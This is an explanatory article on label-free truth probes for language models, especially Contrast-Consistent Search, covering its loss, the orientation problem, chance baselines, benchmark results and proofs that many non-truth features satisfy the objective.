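# Why label-free truth probes often score near chance, and what they detect instead of truth

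## How a truth probe is trained without labels

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations to predict whether a statement is true. The model splits a text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. These numbers depend on both the token and the surrounding text. Researchers treat each list as a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per number. They usually keep only the vector at the last token because the sentence is complete there (Vicidomini, 2026, *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*).

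The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold. The weights define one direction in activation space, and any part of the activations at right angles to it has no effect on the result. *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models* (2023) contrasts probing, which uses the model's internal vectors, with prompting, which gives researchers only the scores that the model assigns to output tokens.

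Training a truth probe on statements that people have labeled true or false is routine. An algorithm adjusts the probe's weights until its predictions match the labels, which are the weak point of this method.

### Why do without labels

Labels contain the mistakes of the people who wrote them, and questions that nobody can check have no reliable labels. A similar problem in training language models motivated Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. A model trained to imitate human text learns human errors, and a model trained to please human raters may produce errors the raters cannot detect. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, expect this problem to get worse as models move into domains where human feedback is less reliable.

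*CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025), which describes a software package for training these probes, gives another, subtler reason for training without labels. A language model represents a good deal about what people believe, so a probe trained on human labels could find that representation instead of the model's own knowledge. It would score just as well on every question that people get right. Only the questions people get wrong would distinguish the two, and the labels for those questions are wrong too.

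Burns and colleagues proposed Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which uses logic instead of labels. If a statement is true, its negation is false. CCS therefore searches the activations for a direction along which statements and their negations always fall on opposite sides, in the hope that this direction represents truth.

### CCS on a single question

Take the question "Are cats mammals?" CCS begins by writing it out twice, once with each answer:

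- $x^+$: "Are cats mammals? Yes"
- $x^-$: "Are cats mammals? No"

A contrast pair is a question written twice, each time with a different one of two mutually exclusive answers. The answers can be "Yes" and "No" or, for a film review, "positive" and "negative". One version is true and the other false, and a script can write both without a label showing which is true.

The language model then processes each half separately, with its own weights frozen, and the researcher records the activations at the last token. Call them $\phi(x^+)$ and $\phi(x^-)$. Real activation vectors have a thousand or more entries, but two are enough to follow the arithmetic. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that the first entry mostly tracks which answer word ends the text and the second mostly tracks truth:

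$$\phi(x^+) = (5.0,\ 3.0), \qquad \phi(x^-) = (-4.9,\ -1.0)$$

The two halves differ far more in the first entry (by 9.9) than in the second (by 4.0). A method that looked for the biggest contrast would find the difference between the words "Yes" and "No", which is useless. Mean normalisation is meant to remove it. CCS averages the activations of all the "Yes" halves in the training set, does the same for all the "No" halves, and subtracts each average from its own group:

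$$\tilde\phi(x^+) = \phi(x^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x^-) = \phi(x^-) - \mu^-$$

If the averages are $\mu^+ = (5.2,\ 1.0)$ and $\mu^- = (-5.0,\ 0.5)$, subtracting them turns the cat pair into $(-0.2,\ 2.0)$ and $(0.1,\ -1.5)$. The gap in the first entry shrinks to 0.3, while the second is still 3.5. Burns and colleagues also rescale each group by a single number, a step they call less essential. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, divide by the standard deviation instead. With either method, the subtraction works best when "Yes" is the right answer about as often as "No", because otherwise it also removes some of the truth signal.

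Next comes the probe. It takes a weighted sum of the normalised activations, adds an offset $b$, and squeezes the result into the range between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function:

$$p(x) = \sigma\big(\theta \cdot \tilde\phi(x) + b\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

With weights $\theta = (0.5,\ 1)$ and $b = 0$, the sum is 1.9 for the "Yes" half and −1.45 for the "No" half. The sigmoid turns these into $p(x^+) = 0.87$ and $p(x^-) = 0.19$, which Burns and colleagues intend as the probabilities that each half is true.

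So far the weights are arbitrary. What trains them is a loss, a number that the algorithm tries to make small, and the CCS loss has two parts. The consistency loss penalises a probe whose two outputs fail to add up to one:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \big[\,p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\,\big]^2$$

For the cat pair this is $(0.87 - 0.81)^2 = 0.0036$, which is small. But on its own the consistency loss has a trivial solution. A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything has a loss of exactly zero and has learned nothing. Hence the confidence loss, which rewards the probe for pushing at least one of the outputs close to zero:

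$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{\,p(x^+),\ p(x^-)\,\}^2$$

Here it is $0.19^2 = 0.0361$. The confidence loss also fails alone, because a probe can output 0 for both halves of every pair and so declare that cats neither are nor are not mammals. Added together and averaged over all $n$ pairs, the two parts rule out both escapes:

$$L_{\text{CCS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[L_{\text{consistency}} + L_{\text{confidence}}\big]$$

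The cat pair contributes 0.0397 to the loss. For comparison, a probe that ignores its input and outputs a constant $p$ has a loss of $(2p-1)^2 + p^2$. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023) shows that the best constant is 0.4, which gives a loss of 0.2.

That the best constant is 0.4 and not 0.5 points to a quirk. The confidence loss rewards outputs near 0 and takes no notice of outputs near 1, which biases the probe downwards for no good reason. Farquhar and colleagues repair it by letting either end count:

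$$L_{\text{confidence}}^{\text{sym}} = \min\{\,p(x^+),\ p(x^-),\ 1-p(x^+),\ 1-p(x^-)\,\}^2$$

Training starts from random weights and adjusts them by gradient descent. In the original work, this takes 1,000 passes over the data. Different starting weights can produce different probes, so Burns and colleagues train ten times and keep the run with the lowest loss, which they can identify without labels. Farquhar and colleagues train from 50 starting points and report all the results to see how much they vary.

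Once training is over, the probe has two estimates of the chance that the answer is "Yes": $p(x^+)$ directly, and $1 - p(x^-)$ by way of the "No" half. CCS averages them:

$$\tilde p(q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,p(x^+) + (1 - p(x^-))\,\big]$$

For the cats this gives $(0.87 + 0.81)/2 = 0.84$, which is above 0.5, and so the prediction is "Yes".

This last step hides a simplification. The average exceeds 0.5 exactly when $p(x^+)$ is larger than $p(x^-)$, and since the sigmoid only ever rises, that happens exactly when

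$$\theta \cdot \big(\tilde\phi(x^+) - \tilde\phi(x^-)\big) > 0$$

The offset $b$ has dropped out. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) give this derivation in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* and conclude that CCS classifies a question only by the displacement from one half of the pair to the other. True and false statements therefore need not form two separate clusters in activation space. Fry and colleagues also advise against treating the probe's outputs as probabilities. On BoolQ, a set of yes-no reading questions, probes on one part of the model UnifiedQA gave much more confident outputs than probes on another part, but they were right 52% of the time, compared with 98% for the less confident probes.

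### PCA and k-means on the same pairs

If only the displacement matters, one can skip the losses and look for structure in the displacements directly. The displacement for pair $i$ is the difference between its two normalised halves, $c_i = \tilde\phi(x_i^+) - \tilde\phi(x_i^-)$. The halves are nearly the same text, but one is true and the other false, so Burns and colleagues reasoned that $c_i$ should mainly reflect truth. For the cats, $c = (-0.3,\ 3.5)$. A question whose right answer is "No" should give a difference pointing in roughly the opposite direction.

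Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which a set of points varies most. Applied to the differences, it picks the unit vector

$$v = \arg\max_{\|v\|=1} \sum_i (v \cdot c_i)^2$$

and sorts questions by whether $v \cdot c_i$ is above or below zero. Zero is the natural place to cut because normalisation has already made the differences average to zero. Burns and colleagues call the method CRC-TPC, for contrastive representation clustering by the top principal component. It has no starting weights to vary and no learning rate to tune.

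Vicidomini proves a lemma that shows why the search needs no labels. Swapping the two halves of a pair turns $c_i$ into $-c_i$, but the sum above contains only squares, so the search picks the same direction. Vicidomini's own pairs are written by hand ("The Sun is a star" against "The Sun is a planet"), which requires knowing the fact, but contrast pairs can be written without that knowledge.

One objection to PCA is that variance is partly an accident of scale. A network can stretch one direction in a layer and shrink it again in the next without any change in behaviour. Burns and colleagues therefore tried a variant, bimodal salience search, that looks for two tight clumps whatever their distance apart. It minimises the spread within each clump relative to the total spread:

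$$L(\theta) = \frac{\operatorname{var}\{\theta\cdot c_i \mid \theta\cdot c_i < 0\} + \operatorname{var}\{\theta\cdot c_i \mid \theta\cdot c_i \ge 0\}}{\operatorname{var}\{\theta\cdot c_i\}}$$

Farquhar and colleagues added k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, set to find two clusters. It places two centres among the differences, assigns each difference to the nearer centre, and moves each centre to the average of its members. It repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. The aim is for one cluster to hold the questions whose answer is "Yes" and the other those whose answer is "No".

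### Which side is "true"?

All of these methods split questions into two groups without determining which group is which, so a probe that gets every question wrong can fit the training objective as well as one that gets every question right. Reversing the sign of both weights in the cat example changes the outputs to 0.13 for "Yes" and 0.81 for "No". The averaged prediction falls to 0.16, so the probe now classifies "cats are mammals" as false, but its consistency loss is still 0.0036. The total loss drops from 0.0397 to 0.0205 under the original confidence loss, because that loss is biased towards zero. With the symmetric version, the total is 0.0205 for both probes.

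Training without labels doesn't determine which of a probe's two answers means "true", which is called the orientation problem. Burns and colleagues use the test labels to resolve it. They compute the accuracy under both orientations and report the higher one, so a probe that is right on 30% of the questions is reported as 70% accurate, and no probe can score below 50%. Roger notes that this takes only one bit of information from the labels, but it is still supervision, and it raises the score of a probe that has learned nothing about truth. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen and colleagues, 2025) also reports the better of the two accuracies for CCS, and Canavan and colleagues choose the orientation in a similar way. Vicidomini chooses it with labels from the training data instead of the test set.

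Burns and colleagues sketched a way to tell which of the probe's two groups is the true one without using labels. Suppose the probe puts "Cats are mammals" and "Cats are reptiles" in opposite groups. If one is true and the other false, then "Cats are mammals and cats are reptiles" must be false, so the group the probe puts it in is the false group. Joining the two with "or" gives a true sentence, which provides a second check. They said this works in principle if the model can handle conjunctions, but did not use it for their results. The probe would also have to handle compound sentences, which are quite unlike the pairs it was trained on. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, later used conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised. The software of Laurito and colleagues instead adds Platt scaling, which rescales a classifier's output using parameters that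 people ordinarily fit on labelled examples.

### What to compare a score with

Because accuracy depends on the choice of threshold, many papers report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen true item a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. If two true statements score 0.84 and 0.60 and two false ones score 0.70 and 0.20, the true statement scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A probe that guesses at random gets 0.5 on average. Reversing a probe turns an AUROC of 0.3 into 0.7, so the orientation problem affects AUROC as well as accuracy.

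The score of a contrast-consistent search (CCS) probe can be compared with a supervised ceiling, which is the score of a similar probe trained with correct labels. Burns and colleagues get this ceiling by using logistic regression on the activations from both halves of each contrast pair together. A high ceiling and a poor CCS score mean that the activations encoded the information linearly but CCS missed it. The comparison slightly favors the ceiling, since the regression can weight the "Yes" half and the "No" half separately while CCS uses one set of weights for both. Farquhar and colleagues report the ceiling's accuracy on its own training data, which inflates it further.

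A random probe keeps its random starting weights and is never trained. Roger proposed it as a baseline after noticing that the original paper had none. Random probes can score above chance because they are also scored in whichever orientation gives higher accuracy, and because many directions in activation space contain some information about the answer.

### The 2022 experiments and what they assumed

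Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models. T5, UnifiedQA and T0 have an encoder that processes the input and a decoder that writes the output; GPT-J predicts text one token at a time, as chatbots do; RoBERTa and DeBERTa are encoders only. The ten datasets were these:

| Task | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Sentiment of reviews | IMDB, Amazon |
| Topic of a text | AG News, DBpedia-14 |
| Whether one text supports or answers another | RTE, QNLI |
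| Completing a story or a cause-and-effect pair | Story Cloze, COPA |
| Yes-no questions about a passage | BoolQ |
| Physical common sense | PIQA |

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) on ten datasets. It used 1,000 examples from each (500 from COPA, which has no more), balanced the two labels, and split the examples 60/40 into training and test sets. Each dataset was presented in about nine different wordings. The averages exclude T0 because it had already been trained on nine of the ten datasets. On average, CCS was four points more accurate than the models' own answers. In four of the datasets, the "true" half of a pair is the one that names the right sentiment or topic, which stretches the word "truth" somewhat because such labels are quite different from facts about the world.

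Burns and colleagues wanted to find what a model knows even when its output is false. To test this, they put a string of absurd answers before each question, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. This made UnifiedQA's own answers much worse, but not the probe's. However, the paper acknowledges that a prefix of correct answers had much the same effect on the models, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop rather than the falsehoods. They did not test models that were actively lying, because they knew of no suitable set-up.

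CCS assumes that few features in a language model other than truth are consistent under negation. Farquhar and colleagues argue that many are, which would make a low CCS loss weak evidence of what the probe has found. Burns and colleagues also require that the model be able to judge whether the statement is true, and that it actually do so while processing the text. A model may know enough about cats to judge a statement about them and still, on a given input, compute only what helps it predict the next word. Its activations would then not encode whether the statement is true. Burns and colleagues wrote that it is not clear when the two conditions hold. Researchers can use a supervised probe to check whether the activations encode this judgment for questions with known answers, but not for the questions without known answers that label-free methods were meant to handle.

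## What score counts as chance, and what the probes score on standard tasks

Chance for a truth probe trained without labels is usually above 50%, even on yes-no questions, where guessing is right half the time. Such a probe sorts statements into two groups without identifying which group is true, so researchers tend to score it both ways and keep the higher accuracy. This raises the score of a useless probe, especially when the test set is small.

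### The score of a probe that has learned nothing

Take a test set of $n$ questions, half of them with the answer "Yes", and a classifier whose verdicts have nothing to do with the truth. Each verdict is right with probability one half, like the toss of a coin. The accuracy $A$ then averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{n}}$$

Reversing the classifier turns an accuracy of $A$ into $1 - A$, so keeping the better orientation gives

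$$\max(A,\ 1-A) = 0.5 + |A - 0.5|$$

With more than a few dozen questions, $A$ follows a normal distribution closely. The average distance of a normal variable from its mean is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8, standard deviations. The expected score is therefore

$$0.5 + \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\cdot\frac{1}{2\sqrt{n}} \approx 0.5 + \frac{0.4}{\sqrt{n}}$$

This averages 52% for 400 questions and 54% for 100, but one in twenty such classifiers scores about 55% or more on 400 questions, and about 60% or more on 100.

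Averaging over many datasets doesn't remove the lift, because choosing the better orientation for each one turns below-chance scores into above-chance scores, so lucky and unlucky results no longer cancel out. If a researcher picks the orientation separately on each of ten test sets of 400 questions, a useless probe still averages 52%. AUROC has a similar but slightly larger lift, about $0.46/\sqrt{n}$.

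Choosing among layers adds to this. Suppose a model has 32 layers and a researcher trains a probe on each, then reports the one with the highest test accuracy. Counting both orientations, that is the best of 64 scores. If the 32 probes are unrelated to truth and independent of one another, the probability that all of them stay within $z$ standard deviations of 0.5 is

$$P(|Z| < z)^{32}$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. This falls to one half at $z \approx 2.3$. With 400 questions the standard deviation is 0.025, so the typical best score is $0.5 + 2.3 \times 0.025$, or about 56%.

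Real layers are far from independent. Each one modifies the output of the layer before it, so neighbouring layers hold similar activations, and probes trained on them make many of the same mistakes. The true lift is therefore smaller, somewhere between two and six points in this example. Choosing a training run by its loss, as Burns and colleagues do, does not add to this lift because it uses no labels.

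The calculation assumes balanced labels. If 60% of the correct answers are "No", a probe that puts every question in the same group scores 60%.

### Probes with random weights

A probe can also beat the coin-toss figure without any training. Roger tested random probes on two models, UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only datasets on which a supervised probe was at least 90% accurate. On some of the easier datasets, the random probes averaged 75% accuracy. CCS did better, though Roger thought the margin was not huge. The CCS team replied that going from 75% to 95% removes four-fifths of the errors, and doubted that random probes would do as well on most models and datasets.

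It seems odd that random weights should get three questions in four right, but a simple model shows how they can. Suppose that the difference between the two halves of a contrast pair is a fixed vector $t$ when the answer is "Yes" and $-t$ when it is "No", plus noise spread evenly over all directions. A random direction picks up only a sliver of $t$. But it picks up an equally thin sliver of the noise, so what matters is the ratio $r$ of the length of $t$ to the typical length of the noise. Averaged over random directions, each in its better orientation, the expected accuracy is

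$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arctan r}{\pi}$$

In this model, a random probe scores exactly 75% when $t$ and the noise are equally long, and 53% when $t$ is a tenth as long as the noise. A score of 75% means that truth accounts for half of all the variation between the halves of the pairs. PCA, which finds the direction of greatest variation, would then find truth almost immediately.

Real activations are much less tidy than this simplified model, but it may explain why random probes do best on the same easy datasets as trained ones, and why 75% is not the right baseline for every language model and dataset. A trained probe's score has to be compared with random probes' scores on the same language model and data. Farquhar and colleagues follow Roger's advice and use random probes as their baseline, with 50 sets of random weights. The 2022 results don't include random-probe scores, so they don't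 show how much of each score came from training.

### The original ten datasets

Burns and colleagues used 400 test questions per dataset, or 200 for COPA, so a useless probe would average about 52% in their results. Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2%, and the supervised ceiling was 83.7%.

Their main comparison is with calibrated zero-shot prompting, which averaged 67.2%. Zero-shot prompting picks the answer to which the model assigns the higher probability. Calibration moves the threshold so that each answer is chosen half the time, which corrects for a model's tendency to answer "Yes" to everything. It raised the average from 62.8% to 67.2%, partly because the labels really were balanced.

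PCA on the differences reached 70.1% and bimodal salience search 70.2%. CCS, which has a more elaborate objective than either, scored only about one percentage point higher.

The averages hide large differences between models. CCS scored 82.1% on UnifiedQA but only 61.7% on GPT-J and 62.1% on RoBERTa. From the floor of 52%, CCS covered 30 of the 38 points up to the ceiling on UnifiedQA, and 10 of the 26 on GPT-J. One likely reason, which Roger also points to, is that UnifiedQA was trained to answer questions like these, while GPT-J was trained only to predict the next token.

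Training a model on a related task is not enough for CCS to score well, though. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned both RoBERTa and DeBERTa on MNLI, a set of sentence pairs labeled by whether one follows from the other. CCS reached 78.5% on DeBERTa, but on RoBERTa it scored two points lower than the model's calibrated answers.

CCS looked strongest on sentiment. With DeBERTa, it classified Amazon reviews with about 94% accuracy. Its accuracy was still 93.7% when Burns and colleagues skipped the MNLI fine-tuning and moved the answer word to the middle of the prompt, which was meant to make the model's outputs uninformative. Predictions from those outputs were 71.6% accurate. So for at least one task and one model, a label-free probe detected something that the outputs mostly did not show.

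### Newer models, easy tasks and hard ones

CCS also scores well on simple material in a more recent model, Llama-2-7b. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained CCS on nine datasets using the model's middle layer, with 30 different starting points for each dataset. With activations taken at the answer word, average accuracy was 99% or 100% on simple comparisons, Spanish–English translations and statements about which country a city is in. It was 93% on Amazon reviews and 87% on IMDb film reviews.

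CCS scored much lower on two datasets that call for some reasoning, averaging 59% on COPA, the cause-and-effect task, and 54% on RTE, which asks whether one text supports another. Some probes scored below 50%, which could not happen if the scoring always used the orientation that did better on the test set, so chance for these figures is 50%.

On the datasets in between, accuracy depended heavily on the random starting weights. On SNLI, which also tests whether one sentence follows from another, the worst of the 30 probes was 49% accurate and the best 90%. A researcher without labels cannot directly tell which of these probes are accurate.

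*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* tries CCS on three harder tasks, as a comparison for a newer method. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the probe has to judge whether a worked solution is correct. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, it judges proposed answers. On Alpaca it decides which of two chatbot responses is more helpful and harmless. The main experiments use Llama 3.1 8B for GSM8K and the 70B version for the other two tasks, and the CCS comparison presumably does the same. All the CCS scores are for the best layer and the better orientation, so they need the higher floor:

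- GSM8K: 67.0% on 2,971 test items. A useless probe would average 50.7%, or about 52% as the best of 32 independent layers.
- TruthfulQA: 63.0% on 1,000 items. The 70B model has 80 layers, and the floor is between 51.3% and about 54%.
- Alpaca: 53.0% on 933 items, with almost the same floor as TruthfulQA.

The GSM8K score is well above chance, and so is the TruthfulQA score if the labels are balanced. Each TruthfulQA question has several answers, and if 60% of them were false, a probe that labeled every answer false would score 60%. The model's own zero-shot answers were also about 60% accurate. The Alpaca score is within the range that luck and the choice of layer can produce, so it is no evidence that CCS found the quality it was meant to detect.

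The widest recent comparison is *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for detecting hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported statements in a model's output. The set-up is less artificial than a list of yes-no questions because a model writes its own responses to items from 17 datasets. GPT-4o-mini compares each response with reference answers and labels it correct, hallucinated or an abstention. Li and colleagues then drop the abstentions and use AUROC to measure how well each of 16 detectors separates correct responses from hallucinated ones.

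On question answering, CCS scored between 54 and 62 (AUROC × 100) on four models from the Llama and Qwen families. SAPLMA, a supervised classifier that also reads the model's internal activations, scored 74 to 81. Perplexity, which measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words, scored 67 to 76 without labels or access to activations. CCS scored lower than perplexity even though it reads activations to find information that the output probabilities don't reveal.

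CCS did better on mathematics, with scores of 65 to 73, and on TheoremQA, a set of problems that require scientific and mathematical theorems, with scores of 62 to 75. On one model, Llama 3.1 8B, it beat SAPLMA on TheoremQA, scoring 75 against SAPLMA's 70. Among the three tasks in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, CCS also did best on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, so the advantage is probably not specific to one benchmark. It is not obvious why the probe does better on mathematics than on trivia.

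Small differences in these scores mean little. A useless detector with a fixed orientation should score below 50 about half the time. Yet no detector has an average below 50 in the main results of Li and colleagues, so scores of 51 or 52 are best read as chance. Some of the test sets are also tiny. HumanEval, one of the two datasets behind the coding score, has 164 problems, and the benchmark keeps a fifth of each dataset for testing, which leaves about 33 items. With that few, an uninformative detector's AUROC would typically be eight points above or below 50.

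The scores in the table are percentages of correct answers, except those from Li and colleagues, which are AUROC values multiplied by 100 and given as a range over four models. The scores for Llama-2-7b are medians over the 30 starting points. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Source | Model | Task | CCS | PCA | Baseline | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | RoBERTa | Ten datasets | 62.1 | 65.7 | 64.3 | 79.8 |
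| | DeBERTa | Ten datasets | 78.5 | 77.0 | 76.3 | 86.1 |
| | GPT-J | Ten datasets | 61.7 | 60.8 | 56.0 | 78.1 |
| | T5 | Ten datasets | 71.5 | 68.3 | 58.8 | 84.6 |
| | UnifiedQA | Ten datasets | 82.1 | 78.8 | 80.4 | 89.8 |
| | T0 | Ten datasets | 77.6 | 65.3 | 90.5 | 90.5 |
| | Mean without T0 | Ten datasets | 71.2 | 70.1 | 67.2 | 83.7 |
| Farquhar and colleagues | T5-11B | DBpedia topics | near 50 | near 50 | – | high, on training data |
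| Schouten and Bloem | Llama-2-7b | Cities, comparisons, translation | 99–100 | 98–100 | – | – |
| | Llama-2-7b | Amazon reviews | 94 | 94 | – | – |
| | Llama-2-7b | IMDb reviews | 87 | 87 | – | – |
| | Llama-2-7b | EntailmentBank | 86 | 82 | – | – |
| | Llama-2-7b | SNLI | 86 | 77 | – | – |
| | Llama-2-7b | COPA | 55 | 54 | – | – |
| | Llama-2-7b | RTE | 50 | 49 | – | – |
| *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* | Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 67.0 | – | about 48 | 78.1 |
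| | Llama 3.1 70B | TruthfulQA | 63.0 | – | about 60 | 92.0 |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | Alpaca | 53.0 | – | about 50 | 65.5 |
| Li and colleagues | Llama and Qwen | Question answering | 54–62 | – | 67–76 | 74–81 |
| | Llama and Qwen | Answers from retrieved texts | 54–57 | – | 62–74 | 70–78 |
| | Llama and Qwen | Summaries | 51–55 | – | 54–64 | 57–67 |
| | Llama and Qwen | Mathematics | 65–73 | – | 63–78 | 75–83 |
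| | Llama and Qwen | TheoremQA | 62–75 | – | 51–65 | 70–79 |
| | Llama and Qwen | Code | 54–63 | – | 54–68 | 60–73 |
| | Llama and Qwen | Use of software tools | 51–55 | – | 66–83 | 86–93 |
| | Llama and Qwen | Multilingual reading | 51–61 | – | 60–79 | 64–75 |

The last two columns don't mean quite the same thing in every row. The baseline is perplexity for Li and colleagues and zero-shot prompting elsewhere (calibrated in the 2022 results). The ceiling is logistic regression for Burns and colleagues and for Farquhar and colleagues, and SAPLMA for Li and colleagues. For the three tasks in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, it is the language model's own accuracy after fine-tuning or prompting with labeled examples. On Alpaca those labels came from individual human raters, who often disagree, so the 65.5% ceiling might be higher with better labels.

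### Absent information and missed information

A score near chance can mean that the activations contain little information about truth that a probe could read, or that the information is there but the probe learned a different direction. If the information is absent, a better training objective won't recover it from those activations, and a researcher would have to try another layer, another prompt or a more capable model. If the probe missed it, a better search method might help.

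A near-chance CCS score can mean that the activations contain little for CCS to find or that CCS missed what was there, and a supervised probe's score helps distinguish the two. The benchmark of Li and colleagues contains an example of each. On summaries of news articles, CCS scored 51 to 55, and SAPLMA, which is trained with labels, scored only 57 to 67, so there was not much for CCS to find. On the use of software tools, where the model has to produce a valid call to an outside program, CCS also scored 51 to 55, but SAPLMA scored 86 to 93. The activations clearly distinguished good calls from bad ones, and CCS missed nearly all of that difference.

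Among the older results, label-free probes were much less accurate than the supervised probe on T0, a model that had seen most of the datasets in training. T0's calibrated answers and the supervised probe were both 90.5% accurate, while PCA averaged 65.3% and CCS 77.6%. CCS rose to 84.8% when Burns and colleagues trained a single probe on all the datasets at once, which suggests that the dominant direction in a single dataset was often specific to that dataset.

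Farquhar and colleagues found a worse failure on DBpedia, where the task is to choose which of two topics fits a text. With T5-11B, every label-free method they tried scored around chance, although logistic regression solved the task. They take this to mean that the answer was linearly encoded but perhaps not salient enough for the label-free methods to pick up. They had left out some of the original datasets on which Burns and colleagues got poor results, so DBpedia was not an obviously unfavorable choice.

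The ceiling in that experiment is weaker evidence than it looks because it is an accuracy on training data. T5-11B's activations have 1,024 entries, so a regression on both halves of a pair has 2,048 weights, enough to fit almost any labels, even random ones, on up to about 2,000 examples. Better evidence for the experiment's interpretation comes from Burns and colleagues, who tested their supervised probes on new questions. The probes for T5 averaged 84.6% over ten datasets, including DBpedia.

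Checking the directions that a label-free method passes over can also reveal missed information. The usual PCA method keeps only the first component, but Schouten and Bloem scored the first five. The second component was more accurate than the first on both COPA (71% versus 54%) and RTE (68% versus 49%). CCS also found a good direction occasionally, and the best of its 30 probes on COPA reached 68%. Luck is an unlikely explanation, since the best of 30 chance-level probes would typically score about 57% on a test set of 200 questions.

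The gap is even wider when they take the activations at the full stop after the answer instead of at the answer word:

| Dataset | First component | Best of the first five |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 51% | 97% (second) |
| Amazon reviews | 53% | 92% (second) |
| Comparisons | 56% | 94% (fourth) |

Anyone who saw only the first column would conclude that Llama-2-7b contained no information about which country a city is in. CCS found the right direction in all three cases, with accuracies between 91% and 99%, so its objective sometimes helps where plain PCA fails.

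A supervised probe's score is an imperfect ceiling for label-free probes. A low score may only mean that the information is elsewhere in the model or isn't in linear form. SAPLMA in its original form is a small neural network, so a high score from it doesn't guarantee that any single direction would do as well. Label-free probes can also beat supervised ones, because labeled training can overfit when examples are few, which may be why CCS scored higher on TheoremQA.

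With those reservations, most of the low scores in the table seem to come from probes missing information that the activations contain. For GPT-J and RoBERTa, CCS scored 16 to 18 points below a linear probe trained on the same activations. For question answering in the newer models, the shortfall against SAPLMA was 12 to 26 points. Alpaca is harder to interpret because fine-tuning a model with labels changes its activations, so it doesn't show what a probe could have read from the original ones.

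Schouten and Bloem examined the COPA examples with the most extreme values along the leading direction found by their variant of CCS. They found that this direction mostly separated unpleasant endings, such as guests going hungry, from pleasant ones, rather than true endings from false ones.

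## Why the training objective fits many features besides truth

On COPA, a direction that sorts endings into pleasant and unpleasant can satisfy the CCS loss as well as one that sorts them into true and false. The loss depends only on whether the two halves of each pair get confident, opposite outputs, and a pleasantness direction can produce these when one ending is pleasant and the other is unpleasant. Farquhar and colleagues proved more generally that every yes/no feature of a question, however arbitrary, can satisfy the loss.

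### A zero-loss probe for any feature

Let $h$ be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question. It could be 1 for questions that begin with "Is" and 0 for all others. Now define a probe by

$$p(x^+) = h(q), \qquad p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$$

According to Theorem 1 of Farquhar and colleagues, this probe has a CCS loss of zero, the lowest possible, and its averaged prediction is exactly $h(q)$. The proof is a matter of substituting the two outputs into the loss:

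$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \big[\,h - (1 - (1 - h))\,\big]^2 = [\,h - h\,]^2 = 0$$

$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{\,h,\ 1-h\,\}^2 = 0$$

The second line holds because $h$ is either 0 or 1, so one of $h$ and $1-h$ is always 0. The averaged prediction is $\tfrac12[\,h + (1-(1-h))\,] = h$. The proof does not use the right answer to the question.

The table illustrates this with four questions. It gives the outputs of a perfect truth probe and of a probe built on the "Is" rule, for both the "Yes" half and the "No" half.

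| Question | Right answer | Truth probe | "Is" probe | Verdict of the "Is" probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | No |
| Are whales fish? | No | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | No |
| Is seven a prime number? | Yes | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Yes |
| Is the Sun a planet? | No | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | Yes |

In every row, both probes output one 1 and one 0, so both have zero loss. The truth probe gets four questions right and the "Is" probe gets two. There are 16 ways to divide four questions into "Yes" and "No", and each has its own zero-loss probe. Most training sets in the 2022 experiments had 600 questions, which can be divided in about $4 \times 10^{180}$ ways.

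A sigmoid never reaches 0 or 1, so a real probe can only approach zero loss. This makes little difference, because outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 give a loss of only 0.0001, whichever feature the probe tracks.

### Flipping the verdict on single questions

Theorem 1 covers only perfect probes, but training produces imperfect ones. Theorem 2 shows that truth has no advantage among these either. For any probe $p$ and any way $g$ of answering the questions, there is another probe $p'$ that has the same loss as $p$ and answers every question as $g$ does.

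To build $p'$, leave the outputs alone on each question where $p$ already agrees with $g$. Where they disagree, replace both outputs by one minus their value. Farquhar and colleagues write this with a continuous version of "exclusive or", $a \oplus b = (1-a)\,b + (1-b)\,a$, which equals $a$ when $b$ is 0 and $1-a$ when $b$ is 1. With $f_p(q)$ for the verdict of $p$,

$$p'(x) = p(x) \oplus \big[\,f_p(q) \oplus g(q)\,\big]$$

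The bracket is 1 exactly when the two verdicts differ.

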